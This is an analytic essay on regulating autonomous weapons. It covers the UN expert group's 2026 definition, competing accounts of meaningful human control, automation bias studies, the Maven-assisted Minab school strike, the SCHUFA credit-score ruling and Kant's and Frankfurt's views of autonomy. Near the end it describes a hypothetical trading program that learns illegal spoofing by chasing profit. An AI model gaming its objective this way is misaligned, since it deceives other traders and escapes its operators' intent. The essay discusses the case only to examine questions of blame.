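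Türkiye put its own conditions on record the next day, none of which changed the definition. It said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to obligations a state already has. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so it did not want the report to bind it to that protocol's rules indirectly. It regards paragraph 25 as merely descriptive, and does not read the references to control and human judgement as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. It also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

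The outcome resembles the pattern in national definitions, where broader wording tends to come with milder commitments. China's 2018 definition covered only weapons that learn and that nobody can stop. In 2026 it joined a consensus on a description with neither condition, in a non-binding report. Its reasons are not on record, so the weak commitments are only a plausible explanation for its agreement.

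After the report's adoption, Austria told the preparatory meeting that the result fell well short of its hopes and that only negotiations with a clear aim would resolve the remaining issues. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but under the consensus rule no majority could have overruled Russia.

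The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. On the 21st, a day after it was due to end, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. The conference instead gave the experts two years to draft a text and did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

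## Meaningful human control

The UN's working definition covers weapons that can attack without human intervention. A rule about such weapons also has to specify how much control people must keep, which since about 2013 has usually been called "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits Article 36, a British campaign group, with making the phrase central to the debate. Amoroso and Tamburrini think governments adopted it because it is easy to understand and ambiguous enough for states with different aims to support. China, for example, has held throughout the UN talks that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*. But China's 2018 definition describes autonomous weapons as ones that nobody can stop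 once they have started, so a state could hardly meet that requirement except by not using them.

### Two premises and four conditions

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for UN delegates, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, a managing partner of Article 36, derived the idea of meaningful human control from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, does not really exercise control. The second premise makes the requirement demanding, because under the first alone an army could comply by having someone press the button.

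According to Roff and Moyes, meaningful human control requires technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that people can find out why it acted as it did. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the machine and the place where it will operate. Someone must start the machine while that information is still relevant, and people must be able to intervene in time. Identifiable people must also face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

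The Harpy, an Israeli munition that seeks out radars, shows why the timing matters. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, a newer version can search for up to nine hours. An officer who checks an area at six in the morning may have excellent information, but by three in the afternoon the enemy may have parked a mobile radar beside a school. The condition on intervention is looser than it sounds, because Roff and Moyes accept that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days and that another machine could intervene.

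Listing accountability as a condition of control looks circular, since people want control partly to hold someone accountable. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN group in March that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful control. Roff and Moyes treat the two as supporting each other, because an officer who expects to answer for a strike has reason to check it more carefully. That is plausible, but a government could abuse the idea by naming an accountable officer as proof of control when she had neither the time nor the information to decide anything.

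Roff and Moyes apply the requirement of meaningful human control to each individual attack. They infer from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack, that a person must make a legal judgement about every attack. A general's approval of a whole campaign is not enough, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a new order. But the law does not fix the size of an attack. If strikes on objects 50 kilometres apart over two days count as one attack because the objects match one description, a single judgement covers them all. Roff and Moyes hope that a control requirement would stop armies from broadening the concept in this way. However, if armies do broaden it, a requirement that applies "per attack" lets one judgement cover more strikes, unless the rule also sets limits in kilometres and hours.

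### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more exact account, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. On that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia keeps her indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street fails the first test, and someone who acts after brainwashing fails the second. The paper adapts both tests to machines.

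Their first condition is tracking. The system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. Good results alone do not prove this. In their example, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

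The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects. The same person must be in a position to understand both. If the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but consider the army responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

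Suppose a driverless bus runs between a railway station and a hospital. It obeys the signals and stops for obstacles, but it is bad at predicting what cyclists will do, so the city gives it a separate, fenced lane. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for vehicles with this kind of weakness. The relevant reasons here are the traffic rules and people's safety, not the wishes of a late passenger. The bus meets the tracking condition if it responds to these reasons, which means it would stop whenever it met a red signal or a fallen branch. It meets the tracing condition if, for example, the operator's safety engineer knows about the problem with cyclists, approved the route because of the fence and accepts that people will blame her if she was wrong. The bus meets both conditions even though nobody watches it or touches its controls on an ordinary day.

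The bus could stop meeting the tracking and tracing conditions without any change to its software. Tracking would fail if the city opened the lane to cyclists. Tracing would fail if the engineer left and her successor believed a salesman who told him that the bus copes well with bicycles. An attendant with a stop button but no view of the road would be able to intervene, but would not solve either problem.

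If control does not require intervention, a machine can be autonomous, in the sense of acting without intervention, and still be under human control. This view puts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven between two camps in the debate on weapons. Some critics hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for a commander to follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that commanders can do so yet. Before launching, a general would have to judge whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether her staff could switch it off in time. Requiring this knowledge in an official procedure does not ensure that she will have it.

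The account accepts an awkward consequence. A commander may knowingly use a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians because she wants the military advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and she understands both the weapon and her own position, so the case meets both conditions. The attack is unlawful, but she is clearly to blame. A treaty that required only this kind of control would help investigators find the culprit, but it would still need separate rules on what commanders may do.

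### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher, identify three purposes of human control and use them to work out how much control is needed. The first is to have a person serve as a "fail-safe actor", who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians or doing excessive damage. Image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, mistakes that hardly any person would make. Even if weapons came to make fewer errors than soldiers, they would make different ones, and a person could still catch some of them.

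The person also has to be an "accountability attractor", meaning they have enough control for a court to convict them fairly if the weapon does what would otherwise be a war crime. Such a conviction requires intent or knowledge. If the weapon does something nobody foresaw, the commander, the programmer and the official who reviewed the weapon can all deny having either.

The last role, "moral agency enactor", rests on the argument that human dignity requires decisions about people's lives to be made by a being capable of moral decisions, which a machine is not. The philosopher Susanne Burri disagrees, arguing that a robot that kills an enemy combatant is no more disrespectful than a lion that hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision to kill to a check on whether the target is legitimate. This role is the easiest of the three to dispute, but it would matter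 most if weapons became very reliable, because it is a reason to keep a person involved even if there were no mistakes to correct.

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single standard of control secures all three roles for every weapon. Control at the planning stage, which the Dutch government favoured, can work for an attack on a bunker whose position the planners know, but not for an attack by a munition that searches for hours while civilians come and go. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw guns such as the Phalanx, which few people object to. Requiring a supervisor with a veto suits those guns, but the supervisor would have less time to use the veto as attacking weapons get faster.

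They propose a default with exceptions, based on five levels of control adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Who selects the target | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects it and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | A program suggests several and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | A program selects it and a person must approve | By agreed exception, such as planned attacks on known targets, or places without civilians |
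| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can veto | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as missiles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks without further human involvement | Not at all, unless the limits of time and place are so tight that the choice is really a person's |

States would have to agree on each exception as a rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly, a person must supervise it and be able to override it. If a weapon can learn or loiter, that would count in favour of Level 1 or 2.

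Amoroso and Tamburrini test the scheme on the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside a box its operator has marked on the map. They call it a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile, not the operator, picks the target. British experience supports their view. An early version could work only this way, which conflicted with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser.

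### Three formulas

Governments have worded the requirement differently. The 2012 and 2023 versions of the American directive on autonomous weapons both called for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The UN group's draft of December 2025 referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

| Formula | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control (Roff and Moyes) | Each attack | Understanding, current information, a timely way to intervene and people who answer for the outcome |
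| Appropriate levels of human judgment (United States) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | A design that allows commanders and operators to exercise judgement |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (UN draft) | Lethal autonomous weapons, as the draft described them | Measures including limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements |

In 2025, Pakistan proposed to the UN group a distinction between judgement and control. Judgement means assessing whether a target is lawful, whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on that assessment by starting, stopping or changing the attack. The American formula requires less than control, because an officer can exercise judgement before launch and have no influence afterwards. It also applies to the weapon's design, which must allow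 people to exercise judgement but is not defective if an officer approves a strike without thinking. However, the American formula covers more weapons than the UN's because it includes semi-autonomous ones.

The four limits in the GGE on LAWS draft are more concrete than anything in the other two formulas. Limits on duration and area help keep the officer's information accurate until the weapon strikes. A limit on the number of engagements contains the damage from a mistake. If the software confuses a certain type of lorry with a rocket launcher, a weapon allowed 20 attacks could destroy 20 lorries instead of one. Under the draft, a weapon also should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. However, the draft gave no figures for any of the limits and introduced them with "should". A November 2024 version went further by prohibiting weapons that operate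 without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the report that states adopted in September 2026 with the Chair's June draft. The adopted report omits the draft's limit on the number of engagements and its ban on weapons substantially changing their targets or mission without human approval. It also omits the requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ban on using them where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects.

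The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states in August to keep that ban and the detailed measures on control. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the information available before an attack, but does not require anyone to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States considered the ban redundant. Austria said it could not understand the objections, because the ban reflected existing law and had long been in the draft without complaint. An officer who cannot anticipate what her weapon will do cannot assess the expected harm, although Israel is right that surprises are normal in war.

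States also disputed the word order. Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgement and control" because in "control and human judgement" the word "human" might apply only to judgement, which would allow a machine to exercise control by itself. The Chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations transcript, uses "control and human judgment", so their proposal appears to have failed.

### Defining autonomy or specifying control

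Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that negotiators should stop looking for a precise definition of autonomy and instead specify the control that people must keep over every weapon. They consider the problem of definition intractable but think the required control can be negotiated. They find the 2017 British definition too narrow. They find the American one too broad because it puts a gun that shoots down missiles in the same category as the Harpy. Neither definition helps a lawyer decide which weapons need closer supervision.

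Roff and Moyes's second premise is a better argument for putting control first. Under the UN definition, a weapon may not count as autonomous if an officer approves each target without checking it, and then none of the duties that depend on the definition would apply. This is the case that led people to ask for *meaningful* control, and it is realistic because people who approve a machine's proposals often defer to the machine. A control requirement for all weapons would cover it.

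The ICRC nevertheless wants a definition first, and called paragraph 25 "the foundation for all subsequent provisions". Stop Killer Robots (2025) likewise asked for a broad definition to set the scope of any agreement. Strict duties are easier to accept if they apply to a limited set of weapons. A requirement to fit a self-destruct mechanism, for example, would not be accepted for rifles. Officials who buy weapons also have to know in advance which ones need special testing. The UN group followed the same approach. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the Chair moved the control requirement from the draft's section on existing law to its section on duties specific to autonomous weapons.

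Critics often complain that control requirements are vague, and Roff and Moyes concede much of this. Each of their conditions calls for a "sufficient" amount of something, which they admit may be difficult to specify. Standards such as "reasonable care" are workable in ordinary law because judges have applied them to many cases. Few military strikes come before a court, so a vague duty about weapons is likely to remain vague.

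Armies would also apply the standard unequally. In September 2026 Russia told the meeting that prepared the review conference that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control, and Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A state that took the duty seriously would have to forgo attacks that a less scrupulous enemy could make. Amoroso and Tamburrini see a similar danger in relying on each country's own weapons reviews. American officials can override the directive's policy, for example, so a weapon that fails a review today might pass a later one. Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, with exceptions only by international agreement, would set the same standard for every state that joined, but Russia sees no case for new restrictions and presumably would not join.

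The problem of definition also remains. Whether a weapon is at Level 1 or Level 5 depends on who selects the target, a question states spent years arguing about at the UN. Amoroso and Tamburrini encounter this problem with missiles that divide a line of tanks among themselves so that no two hit the same one. Each missile literally selects its own target, which is Level 5. Amoroso and Tamburrini put the salvo at Level 1 because an order to destroy that specific line of tanks is so precise that the choice belongs to the person who gave it. The UN group's understanding of a "specific group of targets" relies on much the same reasoning.

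Control has not been easier to negotiate than the definition. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed both the definition and the means of ensuring human control as key disagreements. Eleven months later the states agreed on a definition, while the provisions on control lost much of their detail. This is only weak evidence against Amoroso and Tamburrini, because the definition committed states to so little.

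Rule-makers can rely on a definition of autonomy for some duties and not others. A definition suits duties that arise once for each type of weapon, such as a review before purchase, because the official in charge needs a yes-or-no answer. Duties that people perform in every attack can apply whatever the weapon's category. The American directive already works roughly this way. It requires senior review only for autonomous weapons, but it requires human judgement for semi-autonomous ones too. Outside the military, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, whether or not anyone calls them autonomous.

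Duties of the second kind are easiest to enforce if they include limits that investigators can check afterwards. Suppose a rule allows a munition to search for 30 minutes within five kilometres of a given point, but according to its log, it searched for two hours before it hit a bus. Investigators can establish the breach and ask who set the timer without first deciding whether the munition was autonomous or whether anyone had meaningful control over it.

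## When a human approves what a machine recommends

Rules on autonomous machines often stop applying once a person takes the last step. The UN's working definition leaves out weapons that need a person to intervene, and EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Neither specifies what the person must know or how much time she must have to think. An organisation can therefore sometimes avoid a rule by adding a nominal approval step.

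Suppose software assesses 400 benefit claims a day and an official has to approve each result. In an eight-hour day she has 72 seconds per claim. If a proper check takes ten minutes, she can check 48 claims and has to approve the other 352 without one. All 400 would count as human decisions under a law whose only test is whether a person approved them.

### Informing a decision and carrying it out

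The official is using a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare such software with autonomous weapons. In their account, an autonomous weapon executes a targeting decision that people made in general terms beforehand, while a decision-support system informs a person who then makes the particular decision. The software also has more uses, such as drawing up target lists before an attack and assessing the damage afterwards.

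Autonomous weapons and decision-support software also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier will attack him unless something prevents it. When decision-support software makes the same mistake, the farmer is harmed only if someone believes the software and acts on it, so his safety depends on that person's ability to doubt the recommendation.

The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so itself. But Blanchard and Bruun argue that even an operator who must approve each recommendation may approve all of them if she has too little time to check or trusts the software more than her own judgement, in which case the software becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon. They give the example of Gospel, a system that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza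 to recommend targets. People formally authorise the strikes, but the procedure is reportedly designed to minimise the delay between recommendation and attack.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States, among the parties to the war, is known to have. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was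 a war crime.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump blamed Iran, though he later said he would accept the results of the inquiry. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). There is strong public evidence that an American missile hit the school, but most of what is known about AI's role comes from anonymous officials.

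The software is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. It helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. At the time, officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and suspected ordinary human error.

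Later reports attributed a larger role to the software. In October, Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by EconoTimes, said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility and that Maven included it among its recommended targets. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes instead of the hours it had taken in earlier conflicts, and the specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site. CNN's sources, by contrast, said that the targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that people ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive has said he does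 not know whether or how his company's software played a part, according to Amnesty International USA.

The March and October accounts are compatible. Armies made this kind of mistake long before AI. In 1999, outdated maps led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Maven may have worked as designed and passed an old error on to people who no longer had much chance of noticing it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*. They think the software turns officers from people who question intelligence into people who ratify it. They also cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said that records went years without review although the rules required a check every three to five years. Even a check every five years should have produced at least one review between the building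 of the fence and the strike.

Their explanation fits Bloomberg's account better than CNN's. If the warnings were on the screen, the officers had the information they needed, and an inquiry should ask who put speed ahead of checking. If the software presented an old record as current, the inquiry should also ask who designed the display and who accepted it. Only the Pentagon's findings, or the records behind them, could show how much each failure contributed.

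No published account describes the software ordering the attack. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. If he is right, the strike falls outside the definitions of an autonomous weapon, and the senior review that the American directive requires for such weapons would not have applied. The law of armed conflict applied either way. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the commanders should have known of the risk, because analysts had raised doubts about the school's classification years earlier. They accept that the software makes it harder to trace who knew what.

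Since the strike, Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A program that checks for reasons to stop an attack does a different job from one that proposes targets. The Decoder describes a suggestion that software compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and refer anomalies to a person. Such a check might well have found the school, which had been online for years.

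### Whether weapons rules should cover the software

Blanchard and Bruun write that governments could include decision-support systems in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process, or leave the software to broader discussions of military AI. The existing talks offer ten years of expertise on how people work with targeting machines. But those talks focus on the moment of attack and mostly avoid singling out AI, while the software has many other uses. A separate process could cover these uses, but it would take more time and might produce contradictory rules. Broader discussions would be the most flexible option but would probably produce only general principles. Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three, and recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process.

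The danger of contradictory rules seems the most serious of these problems. If the rules were strict for autonomous weapons and mild for decision-support systems, an army could choose the milder rules by requiring a human to click before each shot. Requiring armies to verify targets and keep records for both kinds of system would remove much of that incentive, whichever forum wrote the rules. The US Senate bill on lethal force partly takes this approach, since it would require a named commander to answer for an attack even if AI only proposed the target.

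A smaller reform could use an existing duty. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. It is unclear whether software that only recommends targets needs such a review. The ICRC argues that the software does need one if it forms part of a weapon or influences how armed forces use their weapons. That reading would cover a system like Maven whether or not it is classed as autonomous.

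### A credit score that counts as a decision

The EU's highest court considered a similar question about loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan after receiving a poor score asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

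The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with poor scores. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading of "decision" would leave a gap in protection, because the credit agency, SCHUFA, could say that it had only prepared the lender's decision, and the lender could not explain how the score had been calculated.

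Under the ruling, SCHUFA itself needs one of the regulation's exceptions, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. If the exception is consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. The lender remains responsible for its own use of personal data, but its formal approval no longer exempts SCHUFA from these duties. By the same reasoning, a weapon system's target recommendation would count as the decision if officers nearly always followed it, although the regulation itself does not cover military operations.

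Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score is a better test than whether a person was involved, though it is not precise. The court did not set a percentage, and a careful loan officer may agree with nearly every low score because the scores are accurate. To distinguish her from a colleague who merely copies them, a regulator would have to look at cases in which the score was wrong.

Other courts have also examined whether human involvement was more than a formality. In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role to be much more than symbolic. Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned a judgment on software that sorted jobseekers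 by their chances of finding work. The lower court had relied on employment counsellors having the final say, and now had to examine how far the software's result determined what the counsellors did.

In a further ruling, in February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the credit agency claimed trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her interest in an explanation. The ruling gives applicants some of the information they need to challenge a refusal, but it does not require the company's staff to look at the explanation before refusing someone.

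### How readily people defer

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Participants identified aircraft in a simulated military task. They made a first guess, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make an operator more likely to defer. But the participants were members of the public taking a survey, so the results may not apply to trained officers.

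Professionals can also be misled by a machine's wrong recommendations, even when they are experienced. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

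In a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice throughout and scored about 85%. The other group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%, even though the doctors were free to ignore the advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have somewhat reduced the effect of the faulty advice, but it did not eliminate it.

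The effort required to disagree also affects what people approve. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, which suggests that employers may be wrong to choose enthusiasts to supervise a system.

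These studies measure different things, so their percentages cannot be combined into a general rate of automation bias. Most also used simulated tasks in which the machine made errors more often than it usually would in real work. Rarer errors may be harder to notice because people get used to the machine being right.

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies may do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt software it would otherwise have had to reject, and blame the official who approved the result when something goes wrong.

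Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it.

People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had spoken to the callers and could look up the families' records, so they had independent reasons to doubt the score. The study is a counterexample to the general claim that oversight fails, but it also supports Green's demand for evidence that oversight works, since the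 hotline could have supplied that evidence.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person may be involved in a decision for reasons other than correcting errors, such as slowing the process down or treating the people affected with dignity. They want lawmakers to specify the person's role and give her what she needs to perform it. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain herself to a human even if the software is more accurate. But this justifies oversight only if the official listens and can change the result, and the official with 72 seconds per claim could do neither.

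Green's own remedy could also become a formality if committees approve software as routinely as officials approve its results. The remedy's advantage is that a committee examines the system once, before anyone is harmed, and can block its use. An official who sees one case at a time may never notice that the software treats a whole group unfairly.

### Tests of real approval

European data protection authorities already reject token human involvement. Their 2018 guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. These requirements, the experiments and the Minab reports together suggest five tests that an inspector could apply.

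| Test | Evidence | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each case, compared with how long a proper check takes | Workloads that make checking impossible | People who have time but do not use it |
| Information | Whether the reviewer saw the underlying evidence, its age and any warnings | Approval of a bare score or an old record | Warnings that people see and ignore |
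| Competence | Results on practice cases with known answers | People who cannot recognise a mistake | Skilled people who stop checking under pressure |
| Authority to refuse | Who may refuse, how much work it takes and what happened to those who did | Staff who need permission or fear punishment | Staff who are free to refuse but always defer |
| Refusal rate | The share of recommendations people reject, compared with the share that are wrong | Near-automatic approval of a faulty system | People who reject the wrong cases |

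To apply the time test, an inspector needs to know how many people checked the targets and when, in addition to the headline figures. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have 72 minutes per target, and officers may have checked some targets before the war. At the 1,000 targets an hour that Woodcock and Dorsey describe as a Pentagon ambition, the same 50 teams would have three minutes per target.

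Refusal rates also need to be compared with error rates. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong and people refuse a share *r*, they catch at most *r*/*e* of the errors, even if every refusal is justified. For example, if 5% of recommendations are wrong and people refuse 1%, at least four-fifths of the errors get through. A refusal rate of 5% would not prove that the checking works, because people might be refusing sound recommendations. If an agency set a quota for refusals, its staff could meet it by refusing recommendations at random.

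A more direct method is to plant errors that the inspector already knows about. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage and recording how many the screeners find. An army could put schools and hospitals into a practice queue that looked like the real one but had no connection to any weapon. The test would show what share of these errors officers catch at their normal working speed, but it would not reveal errors that nobody had thought to plant.

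A rule could borrow from the SCHUFA ruling and treat the software's recommendation as the decision if reviewers caught too few planted errors. The duties for automated decisions or autonomous weapons would then apply. Adding an approval button would no longer be enough to avoid those duties, but the organisation could avoid them by giving its reviewers more time, better information or fewer cases.

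## Autonomy as self-government in philosophy

If reviewers approve nearly everything a program recommends, the program in effect makes the decisions, and one might ask whether it could deserve blame for a bad one. Many philosophers think only an autonomous agent can deserve blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that they call a person autonomous when she acts on her own authentic thoughts and motives and can control her behaviour.

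Suppose an investment fund uses a program that trades shares and adjusts its strategy based on what has made money. Nobody tells it to cheat, but it learns to place large buy orders and cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to rise and start buying, which lets the program sell its own shares for more. Traders call this spoofing, and many countries forbid it. The fund's managers and the program's developers are obvious candidates for blame. Whether the program is also a candidate depends on what autonomy requires.

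### What self-government demands

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant defines autonomy as the will's property of being "a law to itself". A person acts autonomously when she follows a principle because her own reason recognises it as valid for every rational being. To test a principle, she asks whether she could will that everyone act on it. Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he cannot keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and the principle could no longer work. A shopkeeper who charges honest prices only to keep his customers does the right thing, but he takes his rule from something he wants. Kant calls this heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy.

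Spoofing fails Kant's test for the same reason as the false promise, which is that it works only because other traders take the orders to be sincere. If the fund added a rule that blocks spoofing, the program would behave properly but still would not be autonomous, because the programmers supplied the rule and the program would have followed the opposite rule if they had supplied that instead. To be autonomous, a machine would have to recognise a principle as binding and act on it for that reason, even against the goal its makers gave it. Freedom to choose goals would not be enough. A machine that picked its goals at random would set its own goals, which is one of Kaber's conditions for an autonomous agent, but it would not be following any law.

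Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* compares drug addicts who have the same craving. One hates the craving and does not want to act on it. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", does not care which of his desires moves him to act, and so for Frankfurt he is not a person in the full sense. Later philosophers developed this idea into an account of autonomy in which people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Like Frankfurt's article, this account does not require a moral law, so a thief who is wholeheartedly committed to stealing can be autonomous.

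On Frankfurt's account, an autonomous machine would need desires, and also desires about which of them should move it. The trading program is at best a wanton, because it adopts whatever strategy has the highest score. If the fund added a second program to block risky trades, the system would have two layers, but the upper layer would only pursue another goal that somebody gave it. A system that could examine its own objectives and reject some of them would come closer. But a designer could install the approval along with the desire, much as a hypnotist might make someone crave a drug and also be glad of the craving. Frankfurt accepted that a person's desires can be her own whatever their origin. Anyone who finds this implausible needs to add a condition about how the agent acquired them.

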